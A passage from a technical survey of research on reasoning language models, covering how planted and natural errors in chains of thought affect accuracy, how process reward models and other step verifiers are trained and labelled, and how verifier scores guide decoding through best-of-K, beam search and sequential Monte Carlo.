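This can mislead anyone comparing early errors with late ones, because the same method can make either end of a chain look like the part that matters. Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered the same model's accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was there and by 4 points after Garcia removed it. On a separate set of chains with no answer line, the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, fell from 80% to 3% when the first third was wrong and only to 70% when the last third was.

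Larger models were much less prone to this, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong answer line only 1% of the time. The main experiments also asked models to read a finished chain and answer, rather than continue reasoning from an unfinished one. But the confound closely fits Liao and colleagues' altered solutions, which ended with the wrong result. The model that lost 66 points on them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed the wrong line 98% of the time in Garcia's test, so copying probably explains a good part of that loss. Some of Jia and Mu's edits have the same weakness, because they assert a wrong answer outright.

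### One wrong step in an otherwise correct chain

The most extensive study of planted errors reaches a more optimistic result. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. Every model had already solved every problem. The researchers cut each model's own correct chain at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

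- a wrong reasoning step
- a made-up mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- random characters scattered through the current step
- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far

The model then continued eight times from each altered chain, and the main measure was whether at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models met that threshold almost every time. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model did worst. On the logic problems, with a wrong step 30% of the way in, accuracy was 63.4% for the smallest model and at least 94% for the others. After five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, QwQ-32B still got 99.1% right, while the smallest model fell to 45.6%.

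When recovering from a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote chains 9 to 32% longer than the originals. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the error can't be the reason. For QwQ-32B, a correct step added 8% and a wrong one 16%, so the error itself accounts for closer to 8%. Of all the changes, Wikipedia text added the most length overall, between 53 and 665%.

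Paraphrasing planted no error, but it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change and made most models' chains shorter. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the models expressing less doubt. The paraphrases had removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. After most of the other changes, these phrases became more frequent. Adding "Wait" by hand after a wrong step raised accuracy by less than one point on average, perhaps because the models had little room to improve.

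DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 94.2% right after one wrong step on logic in this experiment, but only 28.5% in the altered-solution experiment. The problems here were easy enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve, and Jia and Mu's results show how much that helps. The wrong step also came from a different model, so a difference in style may have made it easier to detect. Models sometimes responded with "Wait" even to a correct step from that source.

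Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. In the paper's printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes it 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step correctly gives the new number as 500 plus the original, and as 12 less than nine times the original.

### Mistakes the model makes by itself

A planted error replaces a step the model had got right, so the model can usually redo that step correctly. Its own mistakes tend to occur where it is weak. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They put arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K. In 55 to 78% of cases, the reasoning carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the model then gave the right answer. The model explicitly corrected the error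 in fewer than 6% of cases.

This kind of recovery was rare when no errors were planted. Phan and colleagues report it on at most 1.9% of all questions, but that total includes questions where the reasoning was already right. Among chains that reached a wrong conclusion, the rate calculated from their figures is about 5 to 11% on GSM8K for the DeepSeek models and a small Qwen model. That is still far below the rate for planted errors, so a test that uses only planted errors will overstate a model's ability to recover.

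### A test design that avoids these faults

Someone who wants to know whether early errors are what makes a particular model fail could run the following test.

1. Choose problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, at several levels of difficulty, and collect correct chains. On problems that it always solves, most errors will look harmless.
2. Cut the chain at a step whose result the later steps need. Make sure that the final answer doesn't appear anywhere in the text that remains.
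3. Make that step false but keep the model's own wording, and have a program or a person confirm that it is false. Work out which answer the error leads to. In the pens problem, a final answer of 66 shows that a planted 38 spread, while 61 points to some other failure.
4. Let the model continue from the altered prefix, from the unaltered prefix, from a version with the step reworded but still true, and from the bare question. Leave the reasoning open so that the model has a chance to reconsider, as *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) does.
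5. Sample at least eight continuations from each starting point and compare them within the same problem. Record accuracy, length and whether the model openly corrected the error.
6. Repeat this with different kinds of error at early, middle and late positions in the same chains.

Suppose the unaltered prefix leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the altered one 60%. Accuracy has fallen by 20 points, to three quarters of its original level. If the reworded but true step also gives 60%, the rewording alone accounts for the drop. If the bare question gives 75%, the model does better starting again than continuing from the error. Under the formula in the previous section, the gap between the altered and unaltered prefixes equals (1 − ε − r)^k after k more steps, so it can also provide a rough estimate of the recovery rate r.

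The other half of the test uses chains in which the model itself made a wrong step. The tester cuts each chain just before that step and again just after it, then samples continuations from both places. If accuracy is much higher from the earlier cut, the step made a correct answer less likely, and a verifier that removed it could have helped. If accuracy is low from both, the chain went wrong earlier or the problem is too hard for the model. The sample should include chains that ended correctly, because failed chains contain only the errors that the model did not repair.

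A simpler version of the test skips finding the wrong step. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cuts wrong responses at every tenth of their length and samples 32 continuations from each cut. It uses only questions that every model in the comparison sometimes solves, so recovery is always possible. With a similar method, *Re²* (2026) found that for most wrong responses, accuracy dropped significantly even when the model continued from only the first 20% of the response.

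### Finding the first wrong step

We know where a planted error is, but someone has to locate a natural one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first line that looks wrong may not be where the mistake began. A model might misread "3 boxes of 12 pens" as 12 pens in all, do several correct sums, and only then arrive at an absurd total. A checker that looks at each line separately will flag the total and miss the misreading.

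The obvious way to find an error is to ask a capable model. On a benchmark of five tasks that require naming the first wrong step, von Recum and colleagues report accuracy of 17 to 62% for GPT-4 and 64 to 92% for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. Finding the first error is harder than judging steps one by one. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, the best model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

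A model's stated confidence in each step is a poor guide to where its reasoning went wrong. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tested whether three models gave their first wrong step a lower probability of being true than their correct steps. The models did so about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another method uses only the final answers. It samples continuations from successive prefixes of a chain and looks for the point where the success rate falls. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) did this for failed AIME chains from Qwen3-4B, with 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes. In the chains it shows, success was high from the early prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low. This takes 160 continuations per chain, and 16 samples per prefix give only a rough estimate of the success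 rate, with a standard error of about 12 points when the true rate is 50%. The method also finds the step that hurt the model's chances, which may not be the first false one, because it misses harmless errors and may flag true but unhelpful steps.

Having the model find its own mistake takes the fewest resources. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tell a model that its chain failed, have it name the first wrong step, and resample from just before it. The new attempts succeeded nearly twice as often when the remaining prefix was free of errors as when it still contained one. Pointing out the error without removing it may achieve less. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open-weight models corrected fewer than 40% of errors even when the researchers told them where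 to look.

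## Choosing a verifier and the data to train it

Choosing a verifier starts with deciding what it should measure. A reasoning step can be true but useless, so a verifier that measures truth needs different training data from one that measures usefulness. The data can matter more than the type of model, because the cheapest ways of labelling millions of steps produce many wrong labels.

### Correct steps that get nowhere

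In the pens problem, the line "The shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens" is correct but doesn't bring the generator closer to the answer. A verifier that checks only whether each step is correct will give the line a high score, and will give another high score if the generator rephrases it.

Fadeeva and colleagues give an example in which a sequence starts from a positive whole number a, and each later term is twice the previous one plus 1. The solver must find how many of the values 2^x − 1, counting from the first term x, can all be prime. A search guided only by step correctness wrote out the terms as 2a + 1, 4a + 3, 8a + 7 and so on, past the twentieth, and these lines scored 0.999 or 1.000. The chain that solved the problem began with the observation that 2^m − 1 can be prime only if m is prime. That line scored 0.903, probably because a substantive claim is easier to get wrong than a routine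 expansion.

A correct step can also begin an approach that is likely to fail. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 7^100. The line "7 × 7 = 49, and 49 × 7 = 343" is correct, but 7^100 has 85 digits, and a model that multiplies it out will probably make a mistake. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, which gives the answer, 1, in two lines.

Prefix value, the generator's chance of reaching the right answer from a given prefix, captures this difference. Progress is the change in prefix value after a step. The table uses invented values for a generator that solves the problem 60% of the time from the question alone.

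| Next step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the last digit of 7^100." | Yes | 60% | 0 |
| "7 × 7 = 49, and 49 × 7 = 343. Keep multiplying." | Yes | 25% | −35 points |
| "The last digits repeat: 7, 9, 3, 1." | Yes | 95% | +35 points |
| "7 × 7 × 7 = 353, which ends in 3." | No | 70% | +10 points |

The last row is a false step that helps, because only the final digit matters and the final digit is right.

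Value depends on which generator continues the chain. A generator that can run code would finish the long multiplication easily, so the second row would show a high value. A value verifier trained for one generator can therefore give misleading scores for another. The correctness of a step such as 7 × 7 = 49 is the same for both. Value also depends on the problem's difficulty. A correct step in a very hard problem may have a value of 5%, and a wrong step in an easy one 70%. Progress removes much of this effect because it measures the change in value from the previous step, but it is harder to estimate. With 10 continuations from each prefix and a true value near 50%, each value estimate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has one of about 22.

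The right signal depends on the task. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that checking that no action in a plan is unsafe may not require measuring progress, while a proof has to reach its conclusion. Guiding decoding by step correctness alone can make results worse. When Fadeeva and colleagues used it to decide which partial solutions to keep, a small mathematics model averaged 46.0% over five benchmarks, slightly below the 47.9% it got with no verifier. With value estimates alone, the average was 58.7%.

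### Kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it needs | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Steps written as code or in a formal language | Arithmetic, programs, formal proofs |
| Classifier that outputs a score | Usually hundreds of thousands of labelled steps or solutions | Subjects close to its training data |
| Model that writes out its check | A reasoning model and a few thousand labels | Harder problems, where time allows |
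| Probe on the generator's activations | Access to the generator's internals and about 32,000 labelled chains | The one generator it was trained on |
| Generator judging itself | A prompt | Anywhere, but the signal is weak |

An exact checker runs a fixed procedure. Python can confirm that 3 × 12 is 36, and the proof checker Lean can confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. The verdict is reliable but covers only what someone has translated into the checker's language, so a program that checks arithmetic will pass 38 − 5 = 33 even if the 38 should have been 36. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) report in *ReProbe* that formal methods often need special training data for the translation and cover only narrow areas such as mathematical proofs.

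A classifier is a language model with an output layer that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each step. Most process reward models have this form, and most have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They are fast because they generate no text. Their quality varies widely on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists an average F1 of 31.5 for a classifier trained on 445,000 automatically labelled samples and 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on about 1.5 million samples that were filtered more carefully. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model given only a prompt, scored 87.9.

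Despite that last figure, asking a good reasoning model to write out a check, without training it first, works badly with smaller open models. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions moved F1 by as much as 3 to 4 points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. In one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. A short round of training fixed most of these faults and produced ThinkPRM, which works through a solution and marks each step correct or incorrect.

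*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds code to the written check. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and a short Python script, then receives the script's output before giving a verdict. If the output contradicts the analysis, the verifier can revise its assessment. The check is still not exact, because the verifier may misinterpret the step when it writes the script.

Written checks have two weaknesses besides the compute they need. The score comes from the probability of a word such as "yes" or "correct", and these probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so it is hard to rank two decent candidates. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that ThinkPRM is more likely to mark a step wrong after it has marked an earlier one wrong.

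A probe uses the generator's activations (the numbers each layer computes for each token) instead of the text. ReProbe passes these numbers through a small network, averages the result over the tokens in a step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. The generator doesn't change. Ni and colleagues report that the probe has under 10 million parameters, while Fadeeva and colleagues, who later trained their own versions, report about 20 million. At either size, it is hundreds of times smaller than a typical classifier.

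Ni and colleagues compared verifiers by how well they picked out wrong steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scoring averaged 0.28. On chains written by Qwen3-8B, the best probe averaged 0.604 and the best classifier 0.565, though the classifier was slightly ahead in mathematics, 0.514 to 0.498. With Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, the classifier scored higher overall, 0.613 to 0.585. A suitably weighted average of the two scores did better than either alone on three mathematics sets, so the two methods probably catch different errors. A probe's main drawback is that it works with only one generator and needs access to that generator's activations, which rules out closed models.

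The same comparison includes a method close to self-judgement, which uses the probability a model assigns to its own step being true. It averaged 0.302, barely better than random, which fits the earlier finding that a model's stated confidence does not locate its first error. However, the best probe was trained on labels that the generator produced for its own steps after being given the correct answer. The generator's labels were therefore useful when it had the answer, and its activations carried information about errors that its stated confidence did not.

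### Step labels from people

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled individual steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Khalifa and colleagues count about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions in its training set. Few projects can afford to repeat this, and in law or medicine the annotators would have to be specialists.

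The dataset is now used more as source material for other methods than as a training set. ThinkPRM used the dataset's labels to filter training examples, ReProbe took its problems, and Fadeeva and colleagues cut its solutions into prefixes to train their value estimate. These verifiers therefore all learned from a similar range of mathematics problems.

Step labels still matter for finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on pseudo-labels (automatic guesses at each step's label) had a very low F1 score on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had the most step-level training data, had the best overall score.

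### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd (2023), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced the annotators with repeated sampling. This is Monte Carlo labelling, and it works as follows.

1. Take problems with known answers and have a model write solutions.
2. Split each solution into steps.
3. Cut the solution after the first step, after the second, and so on. From each cut, have a model write several continuations.
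4. Compare the final answers with the known one. The share that match is an estimate of the prefix value.
5. Use that share as the label, or convert it to "right" or "wrong". A common rule marks a step right if at least one continuation succeeds.
6. Train a verifier to predict the labels.

Labelling steps with continuations doesn't require anyone to read the reasoning, but it takes a lot of computation. For 10,000 problems, with one ten-step solution each and 10 continuations per step, the model must generate 10,000 × 10 × 10 = 1 million continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 1 million steps from long reasoning chains, using 8 continuations per step. This took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or more than two and a half years on a single one.

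The labels measure prefix value, so they can mislead developers who treat them as measures of step correctness. Suppose a step is wrong but the model recovers from it 20% of the time. The common rule marks a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With 8 continuations, it will mark this step correct with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. With 16, the probability rises to 97%.

The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a correct step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all 8 continuations fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, and the step gets the label "wrong". A stronger model would succeed more often and change the label. Yang and colleagues had two models of similar size label the same 1,000 solutions. The labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions.

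Zhao and colleagues label the steps in GenPRM's training data by progress, to correct for problem difficulty. They divide the value after a step by the value before it and mark the step right if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that takes the value from 10% to 9% on a hard problem has a ratio of 0.9 and passes, while a step that takes it from 90% to 50% on an easy problem has a ratio of 0.56 and fails, even though half of its continuations succeed. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 gave worse results. One likely reason is that a harmless step leaves the true value unchanged, so sampling noise alone would push the measured ratio below 1 about half the time. Zhao and colleagues sample 128 continuations per step on the hardest problems and 32 on the easiest.

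Monte Carlo labels need a final answer that a program can check. They don't work well for proofs or plans, where a correct-looking ending is weak evidence that the earlier steps are correct.

### Labels from a judge model

A strong model can label steps if it has the correct answer to compare them with. Ni and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, do this for about 32,000 chains. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of steps from PRM800K and about 90% elsewhere. But if its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 90% of steps would label every step correctly in only about 35% of ten-step solutions. The paper gives the annotation cost as $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another, but even the higher figure is about 6 cents a chain.

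A judge can also catch wrong steps that Monte Carlo sampling labels correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows the judge a step and a continuation from it. If the continuation had to fix a flaw in the step, the judge marks the step wrong, regardless of the final answer.

Many projects keep only the examples on which two labeling methods agree. Zhao and colleagues compared their progress labels with a judge's and discarded every solution with any disagreement, which removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM trained on these examples beat every earlier process reward model with fewer than 72 billion parameters.

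Filtering of this kind removes a larger share of long solutions than short ones. If two methods agree on 93% of steps, about 48% of ten-step solutions pass the filter, but only 23% of twenty-step ones do. The verifier is then trained mostly on short solutions but also has to judge long ones in use. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this shift in a dataset covering 14 subjects. Verifiers that wrote out a check of each step gained least in the subjects where filtering had most changed the distribution of solution lengths.

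### Training on 1% of PRM800K

Khalifa and colleagues needed far fewer labels to train ThinkPRM. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it had the right format, was not too long and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of PRM800K. Training even the largest verifier took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

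For comparison, they trained classifiers from the same base models on all 712,000 labels. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than the matching classifier. The smallest ThinkPRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points from its training, though much of that gain came from learning to finish a check and state a verdict.

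The 1% figure slightly understates how many labels the method used, because it counts labels on the checks that passed the filter but not on those that were rejected. The base models could already reason about mathematics, and a larger model wrote the checks, so the labels served to select good examples rather than to teach the subject. They mattered a great deal for that selection. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered by final verdict alone and ignored the individual steps, they got 128,000 checks instead of 65,000 but a much worse verifier.

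### Chains that correct themselves

PRM800K and most datasets modelled on it stop labelling at the first wrong step. That suited older models, which rarely recovered from a mistake. A reasoning model may notice its mistake and go on to the right answer, but these datasets give a verifier no examples of good steps that follow a bad one.

Yang and colleagues tested three classifiers on two sets of solutions that all reached the correct answer. In the first set every step was right, and in the second the model had made errors and fixed them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's classifier accepted 79% and 27%.

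To fix this, they give two rules to the judge model that writes the labels. The judge must label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, even if the step's own arithmetic is right. It must label a step right if the step fixes the error or starts a sound new approach, and do the same for the sound steps that follow from it. The table applies the different conventions to a version of the pens problem, assuming that the model solving it recovers from its error in at least one continuation.

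| Step | Stop at the first error | Monte Carlo, one success is enough | Yang and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 38 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 38 − 5 = 33 | No label | Right | Wrong |
| Wait, 3 × 12 = 36 | No label | Right | Right |
| 36 − 5 = 31 | No label | Right | Right |
| 31 × 2 = 62 | No label | Right | Right |

A classifier trained on 1.7 million samples labelled by these rules reached a step-level F1 of 0.828, against 0.768 for the best of five others. The test labels distinguish errors from later corrections, which put verifiers trained on a different convention at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison uses final answers. When each classifier picked one of 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, the new one picked a correct solution for 81.6% of the problems and the next best for 77.8%. In a separate test, classifiers trained on the same solutions scored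 78.6% with judge labels and 76.0% with Monte Carlo labels.

Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in other verifiers. About 15% of the ProcessBench solutions they examined contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. Step-level verifiers were especially bad at predicting that these answers were right, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. But faulty steps can lead to a right answer by luck, so a verifier that gives such a solution a low score may be judging its reasoning correctly.

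### What theory says about the amount of data

*Verify to Amplify* studies how many mistakes a verifier has to make while it learns. Balcan and colleagues assume a set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner gets one solution at a time and predicts where the first wrong step is. An expert then gives the true location.

If the learner follows the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far, each of its own mistakes eliminates at least half of them. With N candidates, it therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is fewer than 20 for a million candidates.

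A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that even one surviving candidate rejects, and a false rejection may eliminate only that one candidate. With a million candidates, it can therefore make 999,999 mistakes in the worst case. By the paper's formula, a learner that may accept one wrong step makes at most 1,413 mistakes in total, and one that may accept two makes at most 181. For sets of any size, including infinite ones, the paper defines a quantity that equals the worst-case number of mistakes for the best deterministic learner.

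The maximum number of mistakes a learner can make roughly determines how many training examples it needs. After m problems, its error rate is on the order of that maximum divided by m, so a learner that makes at most 20 mistakes needs around 2,000 problems to reach a 1% error rate.

The source of the training examples also matters. If a verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the generator tries again and may propose a bad step that it would otherwise almost never write. Exchanges between the generator and a perfect expert contain no such cases, because a perfect expert never rejects a good step. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which training on these exchanges leaves either a large rate of false rejections or a rate of wrong accepted chains on the order of d/m, where d measures how flexible the set of candidates is. Training on the learner's own exchanges with the generator lowers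 the second rate to about 1/m. With d = 1,000 and m = 100,000, that is 0.001% instead of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This is another case of exposure bias, this time in the verifier. It suggests that developers should label prefixes that their own loop produces, including what the generator writes after a rejection, rather than rely only on a fixed dataset of solutions.

The "amplify" in the title refers to using a learned verifier to make a weak generator more reliable. A generator that gets each step right half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing ten steps without error. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it succeeds 99% of the time. The paper proves a version of this for learned, imperfect verifiers. The share of wrong chains that get through depends on how often the verifier misses errors, while false rejections mostly make the system answer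 "I don't know".

These theorems assume that one of the candidates is perfect, that an expert can always locate the first error and, for the amplification result, that the generator has a reasonable chance of extending any correct prefix. These assumptions are not guaranteed to hold for neural verifiers, so the theorems are more useful for judging which mistakes take a lot of data to rule out than for calculating how large a dataset should be.

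### Outside mathematics

Nearly all large sets of step labels cover mathematics, so a verifier for another subject usually has to apply what it learned from mathematics. ThinkPRM transferred fairly well. When Khalifa and colleagues used it to choose among finished solutions, it beat the classifier trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems. The tests had only 86 and 200 problems, so these leads amount to about seven and nine problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best classifiers in mathematics, performed poorly on the programming problems.

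Probes trained on mathematics transferred better than classifiers to planning tasks and general-knowledge questions. On these, Ni and colleagues' best probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.667 at picking out wrong steps, against 0.595 for the best classifier. Choosing a correct plan was still difficult. In trip planning, a single sampled plan with no verifier was correct 8.1% of the time. When five plans were sampled, at least one was correct in 36.2% of cases, but the best verifier picked a correct one in only 17.2%.

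Lee and colleagues reached a less favourable result for written step checks. They trained verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. Some verifiers judged each step and others only the whole solution. Each group included classifiers, which gave a score directly, and verifiers that wrote out a check first. In mathematics, written checks did best and step-level classifiers beat whole-solution ones, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects, written checks of the whole solution did best, the two kinds of classifier were about equal, and written checks of each step did poorly.

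The training data probably explains much of the conflict with ThinkPRM's results. ThinkPRM learned from human labels on mathematics. Lee and colleagues took their step labels from Llama-3.1-70B, and the filtering described above removed many of the long solutions. When they deliberately corrupted labels in the mathematics data, the noise strongly affected step-level classifiers but had little effect on written step checks. This suggests that losing long solutions hurt written checks more than label noise did.

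Length can also hurt step-level verifiers directly. They often score a solution by its worst step, so one false alarm can give a flawless solution a low score. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, it will flag at least one step in 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and 55% of flawless forty-step ones. The measurements support this explanation for written step checks, whose advantage over majority voting shrank as solutions got longer (a correlation of −0.61 across subjects). For step-level classifiers, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

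This objection is weaker when the verifier guides decoding in a closed loop. Lee and colleagues tested only the choice among finished solutions, where a false alarm discards a whole chain. During decoding, a false alarm usually means the model has to attempt one step again. A verifier that needs the whole solution can't guide the next step, so its success in these tests doesn't make it a replacement for one that checks individual steps.

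A verifier can fail badly on a subject it wasn't trained on if that subject calls for a different kind of reasoning. One question in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. A verifier trained on mathematics gave scores between 0.48 and 0.84 to the steps of a chain that compared the words' meanings and answered no.

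More varied training questions reduce the problem. Ni and colleagues trained one probe on 2,000 very similar mathematics problems and another on 2,000 that differed widely from each other. The second probe did better on average, both in mathematics (0.388 against 0.354) and outside it (0.578 against 0.525). Lee and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a single subject did much worse in that subject than classifiers trained on all 14. Verifiers that wrote out their checks lost little from single-subject training, and in some subjects they improved.

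## Steering by choosing among candidate next steps

During decoding, the generator can propose several candidates for the next step, and a verifier's scores can be used to decide which to keep. Methods differ in the selection rule and in whether they select among candidates from several chains together.

### Four selection rules

The plainest rule keeps the best of K candidates:

1. Sample K next steps from the current prefix.
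2. Score each one with the verifier.
3. Append the highest-scoring step and delete the others.
4. Repeat until the chain reaches an answer.

*KV-Rescue* (2026) calls choosing among candidate next steps "stepwise best-of-N" because the method applies best-of-N selection to each step instead of to finished solutions. In one version, from *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), the generator writes four candidates at every paragraph break, and a probe on the model's own activations scores them.

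Accept-or-resample, also known as rejection sampling, looks at one candidate at a time:

1. Sample one next step.
2. Obtain a score between 0 and 1 from the verifier, and accept the step with that probability.
3. If the step fails, discard it and return to the first line.

The procedure accepts each proposed step with probability equal to its score, so a step that scores 0.9 is accepted nine times out of ten. The chance that a step enters the chain is therefore proportional to how often the generator proposes it, multiplied by its score. The procedure stops at the first accepted step, which saves work when good steps are common, but it can run for a very long time when every candidate scores badly.

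Beam search keeps several partial chains (the beam) and makes them compete:

1. Start with N partial chains.
2. Sample C next steps for each, which gives N × C longer prefixes.
3. Score all of these prefixes and rank them in one list.
4. Keep the top N, whichever chains they came from.
5. Repeat until the chains are complete, then return the answer of the top one or take a vote.

If N and C are both 5, the verifier keeps five of 25 prefixes, and all five may extend the same parent. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) treats the design as a way of dividing a fixed number of candidates between parallel chains and alternatives at each step. With one alternative per chain, beam search becomes ordinary best-of-N, because the verifier eliminates nothing until the end. With one chain, it becomes the best-of-K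 rule.

Sequential Monte Carlo also maintains N chains, which statisticians call particles, but it draws the survivors at random:

1. Start with N copies of the problem.
2. Extend every chain by one step.
3. Give each chain a weight, equal to its prefix value after the step divided by its value before.
4. Draw N chains from the current set with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. High-weight chains tend to appear several times in the new set, and low-weight chains tend to drop out.
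5. Repeat until the chains are complete, then draw one at random or take a weighted vote.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version. The weight is a ratio because the previous draw already took each chain's earlier value into account. Suppose four chains on the last-digit-of-7^100 problem all start with a value of 60%. Two begin multiplying out the power and fall to 25%. One states the cycle of last digits and rises to 95%, and one writes the false but harmless 7 × 7 × 7 = 353 and rises to 70%. The weights are 0.42, 0.42, 1.58 and 1.17. On average, the next set contains 1.8 copies of the cycle chain, 1.3 of the chain with the false step, and just under half a copy of each multiplying chain.

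Every such draw loses some variety. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) limits the loss by redrawing only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. For four chains, it is 4 if the weights are equal and 1 if one chain has all the weight. In the example it is about 3. The method also proposes random changes to the surviving chains, so that copies of the same chain can become different.

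### Two versions from 2023

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, began with a word problem on which LLaMA-13B gave the correct next step a much lower probability than several wrong ones. Their remedy was to sample a pool of next steps and keep the one with the highest value of

(1 − β) × log(generator probability) + β × (classifier score)

where the classifier judges step correctness and β sets how much its judgement counts. On GSM8K, a fine-tuned model with 778 million parameters got 26.9% right when it always took the most likely token and 34.3% with GRACE. When the researchers set β to zero, so that only the generator's own probability ranked the pool, the result was 27.5%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the classifier, and having a pool to choose from contributed little.

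With LLaMA-7B, GRACE raised accuracy from 12.9% to 16.2%, still below the 20.7% the model reached through self-consistency without a verifier. Voting over several GRACE chains gave 30.9%. A single guided chain can still go wrong at any step, and voting partly protects against such errors.

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, used one model both to generate reasoning steps and to score them. After each step, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether the step was correct, and used the probability of the answer "A" (correct) as the score. Each chain's total combined these scores with the model's generation probabilities. They then sampled which chains to keep, using a temperature to control how strongly the sampling favoured high totals. At a temperature of zero, the method is ordinary beam search. They lowered the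 temperature as the chain grew so that randomness would not accumulate over many steps.

The method raised single-chain accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.2% when OpenAI's Codex wrote its reasoning as Python programs. It processed about 27,700 tokens per problem, versus 300 for one unguided chain, partly because it sampled 16 candidates for every place in the beam. A lower-compute version with two candidates still beat self-consistency on arithmetic with Llama-2 when both used similar compute, but it did worse on commonsense questions.

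### The ideal rule

GRACE and the self-evaluation method both multiply a generator probability by a correctness score. This product is nearly right under probability theory, but it is missing one factor.

Suppose that every step in the prefix is correct. Of all the ways in which this generator might finish the chain, some are correct from beginning to end. The aim is to choose the next step as if drawing from those chains alone. By Bayes' rule,

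p(step | prefix, chain correct) = p(step | prefix) × p(chain correct | prefix, step) / p(chain correct | prefix)

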